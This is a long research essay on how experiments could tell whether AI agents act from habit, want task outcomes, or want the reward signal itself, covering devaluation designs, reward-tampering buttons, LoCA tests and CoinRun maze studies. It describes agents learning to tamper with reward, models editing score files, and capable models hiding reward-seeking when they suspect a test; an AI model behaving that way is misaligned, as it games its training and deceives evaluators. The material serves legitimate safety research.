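An agent that passes a well-designed devaluation test knows something about what its actions lead to, but the test doesn't show which of those consequences it wants. In the example with two levers, the model-based agent stored a value of 1.0 for food A. That number could represent how much the agent wants the food, or how much reward signal it expects after eating. If devaluation lowers both to 0, an agent that wants the food and an agent that wants the signal will both compare 0 with 0.8 and press the right lever.

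The successor representation has the same ambiguity, since R could be either number. Degradation and the two-step task have it too. Free food makes pressing pointless both for an agent that wants food and for one that wants the reward that comes with it. In the two-step task, a person who plans would show the same pattern whether they wanted money or the pleasure of winning. A berry picker that passed all these tests would have shown that it knows picking brings berries. To find out whether it wants the berries or the rise of the counter, an experimenter has to change one without changing the other.

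## Adapting the two tests to artificial agents

In a devaluation test, nausea makes the rat value a pellet less. Changing the training program so that a berry earns a reward of 0 instead of 1 may not have the same effect on the berry picker, because it changes how the program scores berries and the agent may want them as much as before. An agent that picks out of habit will carry on, and so will an agent that wants berries, because it still gets them. The animal test counts persistence as habit, so by that standard both agents would look habitual.

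Experimenters have no equivalent of nausea for a neural network, especially when they don't yet know whether the network wants berries. More training with worthless berries can't take its place, because the agent would pick fewer berries whether the training removed a habit or a desire for berries.

An experimenter can control the results of the agent's actions. During training, every pick yielded a berry and raised the counter. A test has to deliver one without the other to distinguish a desire for berries from a desire for reward.

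### Four changes to the berry field

The design below is based on the animal tests but does not come from a published experiment. Its predictions follow from the definitions of habit, outcome-seeking and reward-seeking. The design assumes three simple agents. One has only a habit of picking, one wants only berries, and one wants only the counter to rise. The two agents that want something know about each change and can plan. Every step takes them a little effort, so they stand still if moving would bring them nothing they want.

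In a five-by-five grid of cells, the next berry is 3.2 steps away on average, and picking it takes one more step. During training, the counter therefore rises about once every 4.2 steps, or 0.24 times per step.

For the first change, the experimenter disconnects the sensor in the basket, so picking still brings a berry but the counter does not rise. For the second, each berry crumbles to dust as the agent picks it, but the experimenter raises the counter by one anyway. For the third, the experimenter disconnects the sensor and makes the counter rise with probability 0.24 at every step, as often as in training but regardless of what the agent does. This is contingency degradation applied to the reward signal. For the fourth, the experimenter opens the gate. Picking works as before, but each press of the button also raises the counter by one.

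| Change | Habit | Outcome-seeking | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berries no longer raise the counter | Keeps picking | Keeps picking | Stops |
| Picking raises the counter but yields no berry | Keeps picking | Stops | Keeps picking |
| The counter rises whatever the agent does | Keeps picking | Keeps picking | Stops |
| A button raises the counter directly | Keeps picking | Keeps picking | Presses the button |

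Telling the three agents apart takes two changes, made one at a time. Making the berries crumble stops only the agent whose goal is to get berries, and disconnecting the sensor stops only the agent whose goal is to make the counter rise.

The randomly rising counter detects a habit that disconnecting the sensor would miss. Suppose the agent has learned to keep picking as long as the counter is climbing. If the experimenter disconnects the sensor, the counter stops climbing and the agent stops picking, just as a reward-seeker would. If the counter climbs at random, this agent keeps picking, while a reward-seeker stops if it knows that picking makes no difference.

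Walking to the button is worthwhile only if enough time remains in the episode. If the button is 12 steps away and the episode has T steps left, a reward-seeker can get T − 12 rises by pressing or about T / 4.2 by picking. Pressing is better only if at least 16 steps remain. A reward-seeker with ten steps left, or one that plans only ten steps ahead, would keep picking and look harmless.

An agent that wants both the berries and the rises of the counter can also look habitual. Suppose it values a berry and a rise equally, and either alone is worth the effort of picking. It keeps picking for the berries when the sensor is disconnected or the counter rises at random, and for the counter when the berries crumble. The experimenter can distinguish it from an agent with a habit by removing the berry and the rise together, since it will then stop picking. It would also leave for the button if it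 had time, unless it valued a berry more than 3.2 times as much as a rise.

The closest counterpart to free pellets would be berries that drop into the basket at random without passing the sensor, so only picked berries raise the counter. An agent that wanted berries would then stop picking, and one that wanted the counter to rise would continue.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes the reward number recorded in a log file from the number the algorithm uses to change the agent. Training favours an agent that wants the logged number as long as its best way to raise that number is to do the task, because doing the task raises both numbers. If the berry picker's display showed a different number from the one the training program read, a reward-seeker might follow either one.

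For a model that writes software, the first change might be a grader that ignores whether the program works. The second might be a fault in the user's system that prevents the program from ever running, though the grader still scores it as usual. The third might be giving every submission the same score, and the fourth might be giving the model permission to write to the file that holds its score.

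### How a frozen agent can learn of a change

An agent can respond to a change only if it knows about it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the other way with probability 0.25. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter lowers the chance of cheese on the right to 0.1, the two probabilities of getting the cheese swap. A mouse that wants cheese will then go left if it knows about the change.

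A frozen policy generally can't adapt in this way, so Kenton and colleagues treat the training process as the agent, rather than the policy it produces. Their example is a thermostat connected to a heater that now cools the room. The thermostat behaves as before, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known this. But experimenters can give some frozen agents new information through their observations, memory or world model.

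The simplest way is to let the agent observe the change. A berry picker that sees only the present moment cannot notice that the counter failed to rise, because this requires comparing two moments. One with a memory can notice, but only after picking, so the experimenter then measures how it reacts to that failure. A visible sign, such as a red tag on the disconnected sensor, could inform the agent in advance if it already knew what such tags meant. But the agent might also falter only because the tag is unfamiliar. The experimenter can check this by putting the same tag on the display, where it means nothing.

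If the agent plans with a learned model, the experimenter can alter the model. For example, if the model predicts that a berry in the basket raises the counter with probability 1, the experimenter could change that probability to 0. But many such models predict a single reward for each situation, with no separate entries for the berry and the counter. Setting that reward to 0 would stop the planner from picking berries, but it wouldn't show whether the number had represented berries or reward. In a neural network, the change might also affect other predictions.

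A language model can learn of the change from its context (the text it is given). This doesn't change the weights, so the same model can be used in every condition. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) stresses that such reasoning uses the information currently available but does not lastingly update the system. However, a statement in the prompt such as "Berries no longer count" can also sound like an instruction to stop picking. A capable model may also suspect a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeker could then hide its reward-seeking because it expected a better score for doing so.

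The experimenter can instead leave the prompt unchanged and train the model further on documents that describe the change, as Højmark and colleagues do. The documents must describe only what earns reward. If they described models that had stopped picking, the model could imitate those models.

This training produces a new model, but the experimenter wants to know about the old one. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that such training can undo some of a model's safety training. Apollo's models also often failed to recall the new facts during harder tasks, although they answered correctly when asked about them directly. A reward-seeker that failed to recall the new fact during a task would appear to be acting from habit.

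The same list includes two methods that take less work. An experimenter can insert the fact into the model's written reasoning and let it continue, but this works poorly if the model never writes down the reasoning that matters. The experimenter can also add a pattern to the network's internal activity, which is called steering, but it is unclear whether any such pattern could encode a belief as specific as "the counter ignores berries, but the owner still wants them".

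Whichever method the experimenter uses, the model has to learn both that the counter ignores berries and that the owner still wants them. A helpful model that learns only that berries no longer earn reward may conclude that nobody wants them, and stop. It would then look like a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues saw something similar in models they had trained to please one particular party. When these models were told what a different party preferred, they inferred that the party they were trained to please must prefer it too.

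### The first chance to tamper

In the table, the agent goes to the button only if it is pursuing a higher count. That assumes the agent has never pressed the button before. Suppose the gate had been open during training and a Q-learning agent had pressed the button by accident. Each rewarded press would have raised the stored value of pressing, and the agent would now press because that value is high. It could do this without representing what the counter is for, just as a rat can press from habit without expecting food.

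Agents readily learn to tamper. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), all 80 agents in four conditions with a tampering action came to use it. In one of these conditions, only 1 of 20 agents solved the task, compared with all 20 when tampering was unavailable. This shows that reward can train tampering, but a learned habit would be enough to explain the tampering.

An experimenter can test for such a habit by devaluing the tampering itself, which means disconnecting the button, making sure the agent knows, and watching without giving feedback. If the agent keeps pressing, habit is a good explanation. If it stops, it was pressing for something the button produced, which may be the rise of the counter or just the click.

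An agent's first chance to tamper is more informative, provided that training has never rewarded tampering or anything much like it, because a stored value then can't explain why the agent presses its reward button. The rubbish-collecting robot in TurnTrout's *Reward is not the optimization target* would leave its button alone, while the agent that Cohen and colleagues imagine would press it.

An agent might press the button at first just to find out what happens, so it should know what the button does before it can reach it. A second button that looks the same but is connected to nothing provides a further check. An agent that presses both equally often is probably curious or attracted to buttons in general.

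Only the first press counts if the agent is still learning, because a rewarded press makes the next one more likely. Freezing the weights prevents this, but an agent with a memory can still learn within an episode. An experimenter can clear the agent's memory before each episode and record whether it presses at all.

The condition that training never rewarded tampering is easy to meet for a berry picker but hard for a language model. Developers train language models on many tasks, some of which may have rewarded editing a test or a score file. If so, a new kind of score file is only partly new to the model, and how new depends on what the training records contain.

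Experimenters can also get a misleading result by adjusting a test until it shows the behavior they are looking for, a problem that Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) call circular analysis in *Propensity Inference*. Suppose an experimenter keeps adjusting the field until the agent presses the button, then disconnects the button and sees fewer presses. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because the experimenter picked a version of the field with an unusually high number of presses. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting their tests on randomly chosen versions of each scenario, including versions without the supposed motive.

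### Checks on the result

An agent can stop picking for reasons unrelated to its goals, or keep picking without having a habit. Animal researchers deal with this by comparing groups. With artificial agents, the experimenter can make a better comparison by copying an agent exactly, then altering the original's field and leaving the copy's unchanged.

In a related experiment in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) had pairs of identical copies of a small language model play a game in which each copy answered A or B twice. For one copy, the sequence "B, then A" earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and any other sequence did so with probability 0.1. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Over eight pairs, the copies whose answers affected their rewards gave "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the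 other copies did so in 634.

Schulz tested whether control over rewards affects how quickly a model later learns a new task, so the experiment doesn't show what either copy was pursuing. But the berry experiment can use the same pairing, by making the altered agent's counter rise exactly when its twin's does. Both agents then see the same rises, but only the twin controls them.

When two animals form such a pair, differences between the individuals can bias the comparison. Identical copies avoid that problem at first, but they can become different if they keep learning. Schulz's twins ended up practising different answers, which could have explained part of the later difference between them. In a second experiment, both twins therefore trained on the same answers. In the berry field, it is simpler to stop both copies from learning.

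The second check is whether the agent keeps taking an action that the change doesn't affect. Suppose the agent trained with red and blue berries, each of which raised the counter. The experimenter then disconnects only the sensor for red berries. If the agent also stops picking blue ones, it has probably been confused by the change or misunderstood what it was told about it. Language models need this check because many things other than consequences affect what they do. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of scenarios in which 23 models could do something their users would disapprove of. Features such as threats to the model, conflicting goals and whether the action would work explained the models' behaviour about as well as features such as general instructions and irrelevant text.

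Third, the experimenter has to check that the agent knows the new fact. *General Habit Propensity Relates to the Sensation Seeking Subdomain of Impulsivity* describes such a check with people. Participants had learned which key press produced which animal picture. Before running the habit test, the experimenters crossed out one of two pictures and asked participants to press the key for the other. The check can change the conclusion. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* reviews 11 devaluation tests with drug users and finds that only three support the view that addiction is a habit. It argues that the users in these three tests may not have been engaged in the task and may not have learned what their actions produced.

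An experimenter can ask a language model about the counter directly, but has to give a berry picker, which can't answer questions, a different choice that depends on the same fact. Two unfamiliar chutes could each deliver a red berry, one through the disconnected sensor and one through a working sensor. A reward-seeker that knows which sensor is disconnected should choose the working one. This check also guards against a change that had too little effect, a problem that *The evaluation of devaluation* found in experiments with snacks. Gillan and colleagues ran a similar check after making one kind of coin worthless. When people could simply collect coins, they took an average of 5.4 valuable ones and 0.6 worthless ones.

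An agent that wants only berries has no reason to prefer either chute, so its choice between them would reveal little about what it knows of the counter. The experimenter would have to infer that from the agent's predictions, if the experimenter can read them. The agent's ignorance matters less when the change affects only the counter, because it would keep picking whether or not it knew.

The agent must also be able to act on what it knows. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) begins with ordinary tests of skill because consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability instead of the absence of a goal. A berry picker that has never stood still may be unable to stop. Rewarding it for waiting in some training episodes would give it that ability without teaching it anything about disconnected sensors.

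Finally, the experimenter can compare brief with extended training. With rats this takes separate groups, but an engineer can save copies of the same agent after 10,000 steps and after a million. A habit account predicts that the copy with more training will respond less to a change, even though both copies have equally good information about it. If both ignore the change equally, habit may still be the cause, because it could have formed within the first 10,000 steps. The experimenter also cannot assume that long training produces habits, since *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes many studies in which it did not.

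### Scoring the response

One score can combine these comparisons. Suppose the experimenter disconnects the sensor for red berries, then shows frozen agents one berry at a time, some red and some blue. The table gives invented percentages of the berries they pick.

| Agent | Red berries | Blue berries |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered copy | 90% | 90% |
| Copy that knows red berries no longer count | 50% | 80% |

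Picking falls by 40 percentage points for red berries and by 10 for blue ones. The fall for blue berries measures general disturbance, so the score is the difference between the two falls:

score = (90 − 50) − (90 − 80) = 30 percentage points

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. Schulz scored the language models similarly, taking each copy's improvement from its own starting point and subtracting its twin's improvement.

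Percentage points can mislead when an action is very rare or very common. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, although the first is a much larger relative change. They therefore compare odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the invented example, the odds of picking a red berry fall from 9 to 1, a factor of 9, and the odds for blue berries fall from 9 to 4, a factor of 2.25. The score is the ratio of these factors, 9 / 2.25 = 4. A score of 1 would mean no specific response to the change. Odds are the better scale for a first chance to tamper, because even a worrying agent may press the button only rarely.

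The experimenter needs one such score for removing the rise of the counter and another for removing the berry. An agent that scores 4 when red berries stop counting and 1.1 when they crumble responds to the reward signal and hardly at all to the berries. Scores near 1 on both would suggest a habit, but only if the agent knows about both changes, can stop picking, and keeps picking when the berry and the rise disappear together. If a copy from early in training scored 4 and the fully trained copy scores 1.2, a habit that grew with practice becomes more plausible.

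An experimenter with berry pickers should train several from different starting weights and calculate a score for each. Ten thousand episodes with one trained agent show precisely what that agent does, but another training run might have produced a different one. Schulz likewise counted each pair of twins as a single observation. In each of the first eight pairs, the twin whose rewards had depended on its answers later learned faster. If neither twin had an advantage, the probability that all eight differences would point the same way would be 2/256, or about 0.0078.

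### A proposed experiment

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation experiment for an artificial agent, which they have not run. They want to find out whether people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for outcomes that have become worthless because of weak goal-directed control or an excess of habit.

In this design, an agent earns rewards for giving certain responses to certain cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The test gives no feedback, so the agent cannot learn from it. The two explanations make different predictions about whether the agent will keep responding for the devalued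 outcome.

| Measurement | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent ignores devaluation | After brief and extended training alike | Only after extended training |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the pathway from cue to response | Does not restore sensitivity | Restores sensitivity |

A language model might keep responding after long training because its training text describes people who do so out of habit. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a "told copy", which is the same model without the long training but with a description of that training in its context. If the told copy also keeps responding, the experimenter cannot distinguish the effect of the training from the effect of the description. If it does not, the training probably had an effect that the description did not, provided that the told copy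 can use such descriptions in another task. This is still fairly weak evidence, because a training history may affect a model differently in its context than in its weights.

Silencing the pathway gets around this problem because it changes the network without changing the text. Coutureau and Killcross did something similar when they made rats sensitive to devaluation again by switching off part of their frontal cortex. Behaviour alone could not settle the matter because, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* points out, behavioural tests can show that an agent uses predictions about its actions, but not how it computes them.

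The proposal doesn't separate the outcome from the reward signal. If the experimenter sets the reward to zero without telling the agent, an agent that wants the outcome for its own sake will keep responding, and the experimenter would count it as insensitive to devaluation. Telling the agent that the outcome is "worthless" could mean either that the grader has stopped rewarding it or that the user has stopped wanting it. An experimenter could fix this by changing the two separately, as in the berry field, and silencing the pathway after each change.

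A bigger obstacle is finding a pathway that the experimenter can silence. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current networks rarely have separate parts for habits and for goal-directed choice. An engineer could build a small agent with a planner and a separate table of stored responses, then switch off the table. In a language model, the two kinds of processing, if both exist, probably share many weights, so silencing one could damage the other.

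## What experiments on game and control agents show

The closest machine counterpart of outcome devaluation is a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to check whether a learning program uses a model of its world. The test is based on ones that neuroscientists use with people and animals.

The agent moves through a space with an exit at each end, T1 and T2, and earns a reward only by reaching an exit. At first, the reward is 4 for T1 and 2 for T2. Later the reward for T1 falls to 1, while the reward for T2 stays the same. In the simplest version, the space is a grid of 25 by 4 cells, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.97. A reward therefore halves in about 23 steps, so the agent should head for T1 from almost anywhere before the change and for T2 afterwards.

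The test has three phases. In the first, the agent trains from starting points all over the grid until its learning settles. In the second, reaching T1 gives a reward of only 1, and every episode starts close to T1, beyond a one-way passage. The agent can't go back through the passage, so it learns that T1 has become a poor exit but gets no new experience of the rest of the grid. In the third, it can start anywhere again and keeps learning. At intervals, the experimenters switch learning off, start the agent about halfway between the exits, and record how often it reaches T2 in time.

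The one-way passage serves the same purpose as keeping a rat away from the lever while it learns to dislike the food. Without the passage, the agent could walk the whole route to T1, collect a reward of 1 instead of 4, and correct its stored values along the way. An agent that heads for T2 at the start of the third phase has combined T1's new reward with what it had already learned about the routes.

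The score, called regret, counts how much extra training the agent needs:

regret = sum of (1 − share of episodes ending at T2) × training steps between evaluations

If the experimenters evaluate the agent every 1,000 steps, and it reaches T2 in none of the episodes, then in half, then in all, its regret is 1,000 + 500 + 0 = 1,500. The table gives the results for simple learners on the grid. Sarsa is a model-free method similar to Q-learning, and this version passes each reward back over many earlier steps.

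| Learner | Regret, in thousands of steps |
|---|---|
| Learned model, recalculates the value of every cell | 0 |
| Learned model, updates only the current cell | 1.72 |
| Sarsa | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 39.52 |

The planner in the top row still scored 0 when van Seijen and colleagues made it learn its model ten times more slowly, or added irrelevant detail that multiplied the number of states by five. When trained from scratch with the irrelevant detail, the planner had a regret of 32.98, close to the 30.09 that Sarsa had without the detail. The two would have looked alike on ordinary learning speed, but their LoCA scores differed.

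Using a model did not always keep regret low. Van Seijen and colleagues also tested models that predict where the agent will be several steps later if it behaves as usual. Regret was 1.68 with a one-step model, 24.87 with a two-step model and 34.77 with a five-step model. The longer predictions include the agent's old trip to T1, as do the counts in a successor representation.

### Planning programs that failed

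DeepMind's program MuZero plays Go, chess and Atari games by searching ahead in a model it has learned. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a classic control problem in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom, with the car almost at rest. MuZero's regret was 2.24 with the best settings and between 2.46 and 6.12 with the others in the comparison, while Sarsa's was 7.30. MuZero therefore did better than Sarsa but fell well short of an ideal planner.

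The 2.24 may not even be evidence of partial planning. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) points out that regret builds up in the third phase, when the agent can revisit the whole space. Nearly any learner recovers then, and better exploration can speed up the recovery as much as planning can. The paper's improved test therefore scores the second phase. An agent passes if it could do nearly as well as possible from any starting point while its training is still confined to the area around T1.

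Wan and colleagues ran this test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two programs that learn a model of the world from images. The agent controlled a jointed arm, and there were two targets in opposite corners, one of them inside a one-way boundary. Both programs learned the original task, but neither adapted in the second phase.

Wan and colleagues identify four causes of such failures. Some planners update their value estimates only for the states they are visiting, so a change at T1 never affects their estimates for the rest of the space. This may be part of MuZero's problem. Some models' predictions depend on the agent behaving as it did before. The other two causes involve the replay buffer, the store of past experience on which a neural network trains. A large buffer still contains many episodes in which T1 gave a reward of 4, and these keep the model's estimate for T1 too high. With a small buffer,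 the network soon trains only on the area around T1 and forgets the rest, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

When DreamerV2 kept its old experience in the replay buffer, it still predicted too much reward at T1 at the end of the third phase. Emptying the buffer at each change let it learn the new reward for T1, but made its predictions for the rest of the space completely wrong.

DreamerV2 failed to adjust after its old destination lost value because it was training its policy on wrong reward predictions. It resembled the rats that had been ill after drinking sugar water but had not yet tasted it again, and so were still acting on an outdated value. Wan and colleagues could tell because they read the reward predictions directly from the model. Without that check, failing LoCA is weak evidence of habit, since wrong predictions can produce the same behavior.

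A planner with bad information can collect less reward than a learner without a model. In a grid version of the test, Sarsa, which has no model, kept going to T1 in the second phase and collected a reward of 1 each time. Two planners that failed to adapt mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing.

Wan and colleagues did get a modified version of Dyna to pass. Dyna is an older design that learns from simulated steps as well as real ones. The modified version simulated steps from states it had recently visited, and used a simple representation in which learning about one state hardly affects others. It came close to the best possible return in the second phase, even when chance partly determined where its actions led. A neural-network version did not adapt well with any of the settings they tried. When they trained it for longer near T1, it eventually lost everything it had learned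 about the reward at T2.

### Repairs and newer agents

These were the leading model-based programs of 2020 to 2022. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a fix for their memory problem. When new experience arrives, the program deletes only the old records from the same neighbourhood. This removes the outdated records of T1 but keeps those of other areas, so the network does not forget those areas. PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted after this change, so their earlier failures came largely from how they stored experience.

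Later studies have mostly looked at broader changes. *Mars* (2024) tested DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, in altered versions of Crafter, the survival game it had trained in. Its reward fell from 11.5 in the original game to 6.4 with different survival rules, 5.3 with different terrain, and 1.2 when both of these and the steps needed for tasks were changed. These drops are weak evidence about habit, because a new world can make an agent's skills inadequate as well as change what is worth pursuing.

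In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), DreamerV2 also failed to adapt when a grid world changed. Its world model kept predicting harm from lava after the change, and its policy depended on that model. Another program, WorldCloner, which learns explicit rules about objects, adapted faster than a network without a world model, but it never fully recovered when too much of its experience was imagined.

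*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) adds a change detector to DreamerV3, so that the system automatically trains the agent further when it meets unfamiliar conditions. Recovering through more training in the changed world is different from passing LoCA, where the agent must work out how a change affects routes it has not retried.

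### Learning that continues during the test

In LoCA, the agent's weights keep changing while it learns about T1, and the experimenters freeze them only for evaluations. Passing shows that a learning algorithm can use new information to change the agent's behavior in places it has not revisited, but not that the agent could respond to such information once its weights were permanently frozen.

DreamerV3 plans only during training. Its world model generates imagined episodes, which looked 15 steps ahead in the 2026 robot study, and its policy trains on them. When the finished agent acts, its policy maps its estimate of the current state directly to an action. If an engineer froze DreamerV3 after the first phase and corrected the reward for T1 in its world model, it would still head for T1. MuZero and PlaNet search their models before each action, so the same correction could change what they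 do next.

LoCA also can't distinguish outcome-seeking from reward-seeking. The change affects only the reward that the training program assigns for reaching T1, not the event itself. An agent that switches to T2 may have been pursuing that reward. Or it may have wanted to reach T1 until training in the second phase lowered how much it valued doing so, as the demon in Byrnes's account would. Passing is therefore evidence against a fixed habit of going to T1, but it is consistent with both kinds of goal.

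### Planning-like choices from a frozen network

Some agents with frozen weights can respond to new information because it reaches them as an observation. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a model-free policy-gradient method to train a small recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. The network's inputs included its last action and the reward that followed.

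One task was a version of the two-step task, in which a first choice usually, but not always, leads to a particular second state. One of the two second states gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and the better state varied at random between episodes. The researchers froze the network's weights after training. The network then tended to switch its first choice after a rare transition led to a reward, as a planner would. Without the reward input, it did no better than chance.

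This rules out a policy that responds to each state the same way regardless of recent rewards. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the network was not planning. The link between first choices and second states never changed, so fixed rules like those of Akam and colleagues' simulated agents were enough to produce this behavior.

Another experiment gave the network 11 levers and five pulls. Nine levers gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5, but the network had no advance information about which one gave 5. The eleventh gave 1 or less, and the amount indicated which lever gave 5. The frozen network pulled the eleventh lever first and the best lever on the other four turns. Its first pull earned 0.55 on average, less than the 1.4 expected from a random pull of the other ten, but the next four earned 20 in total. A person who did this would probably have thought ahead, but the network may have learned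 only to start with lever 11 and then pull the lever that its reward indicated.

Like the experiment with the network that switched levers after five losses, neither experiment shows that the network pursued reward. These tasks also contain no object, such as a coin or berry, that the network could have pursued instead, so they cannot separate outcome-seeking from reward-seeking.

Researchers later made the two-step task harder to solve by habit. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the transitions sometimes reverse and the network receives a signal showing which arrangement currently applies. The network again produced the planner's pattern, although a network could still do this by learning one response for each combination of transitions and rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues are more confident than Wang's group was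 in 2016 that such networks can learn genuinely model-based computations, and they cite a 2018 follow-up by Wang and others as evidence.

### A network that forms habits

Moskovitz and colleagues also tested whether long training makes an artificial agent persist with an action that no longer earns reward. Their agent has two recurrent networks. The control network chooses the actions, and the default network learns to imitate it under pressure to stay simple. Training pushes the control network to earn high reward but penalizes it when its choices differ from the default network's.

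The agent could press a lever or rest. The researchers first trained it for between 100 and 2,000 trials, then changed the rewards and trained it for another 750 trials.

| Stage | Reward for pressing | Reward for resting |
|---|---|---|
| First training | 1 on half the trials | 0.1 |
| Omission | 0 | 1.1 on half the trials, otherwise 0.1 |
| "Contingency degradation" | 0 | 0.1 |

The label in the bottom row is misleading. Unlike in Hammond's experiment, pressing no longer produces any reward and the larger reward disappears, so the test is closer to extinction.

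The longer the agent had trained at first, the more it pressed after the change. The effect was weaker when the researchers removed the default network. The penalty explains why. If the default network stayed fixed, the best compromise for the control network would be:

odds of pressing = default odds × exp[(reward for pressing − reward for resting) / 0.1]

The 0.1 is the weight of the penalty in these experiments. In omission, pressing pays 0 and resting pays 0.6 on average, so the exponential factor is about 0.0025. Suppose that after brief training the default network presses on 95% of trials, which is odds of 19 to 1. The best compromise is then to press on 4.5% of trials. If long training has raised the default to 99.9%, or 999 to 1, the best compromise is to press on 71%, although pressing earns nothing. (These two default percentages are invented for illustration.)

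The agent kept pressing even though resting earned more reward, which counts against the view that a desire for reward alone controlled it. But the researchers designed the default network to explain habits in animals, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks form similar habits. The agent also kept learning throughout, so when it did press less, further training may have replaced one response with another.

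The two-part design lets researchers switch off one part, as Schulz and Scheuber propose for their own experiment. In a navigation task, a cue indicated which of two places was the goal, and one place was the goal in 90% of training episodes. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more frequent goal, regardless of the cue.

### The coin and the end of the level

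Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin, worth a reward of 10, at the right-hand end. They then placed the coin elsewhere to separate it from its usual location, and the agent mostly ran past it.

An agent that ignores the coin still hits it fairly often by accident, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The 3.63-percentage-point gap may exist only because the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was visible behind it.

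The agent might instead have been heading for the wall, since that was where it had always found the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, it kept going through it. Its behaviour fits a habit of moving right, or a goal of getting as far right as possible, but not a goal of reaching the wall or the coin.

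Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the network that predicts how much reward is still to come. During training, the algorithm uses these predictions to adjust the policy. The researchers compared the critic's predictions for 950 images of levels with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the prediction was highest just before it did so.

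If the agent had chosen its moves by the network's prediction of future reward, it would have stopped at the wall or returned to it, but it did neither. This is evidence against reward-seeking in this agent, though not conclusive, because the policy could in principle contain a different estimate of reward.

The agent went for the coin much more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

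An agent that finds coins anywhere has learned more than a habit of running right. It might want coins, want the reward that coins always brought in training, or have learned a flexible response to seeing a coin. Disconnecting coins from reward, as with the sensor in the berry field, would not help distinguish these possibilities, because the policy's only input is the current image of the game, which looks the same whether or not the coin gives reward.

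### More keys than chests

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to devaluation. The agent explored a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys worthless.

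The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The game displays pictures of collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

A competent agent that valued keys only for opening chests would have ignored the spare ones. So would an agent that wanted reward and understood how to get it, because the detour delayed the last reward. The agent could have had a habit of approaching keys or come to want them for their own sake. It could also have wanted chests but been unable to work out how many keys it needed. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to test separately whether the agent could choose based on the numbers of keys and chests.

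### The network that looks for cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner in training, the agent went to that corner in the test and ignored cheese elsewhere. Other agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a larger region around the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is a detailed study of one of these other agents. Alex Turner, whose essay argues that training rarely produces reward optimisers, supervised the study.

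During this agent's training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of cells in the top right corner. The researchers tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that block and the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes and headed for the corner in many of the others, so neither destination alone explains its behaviour.

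Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the fork in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length. If the agent were planning by weighing the cheese against the effort of getting there, its choices should depend on path length. The strong effect of straight-line distance suggests that the sight of nearby cheese draws the agent towards it, which is closer to responding to a cue than to planning.

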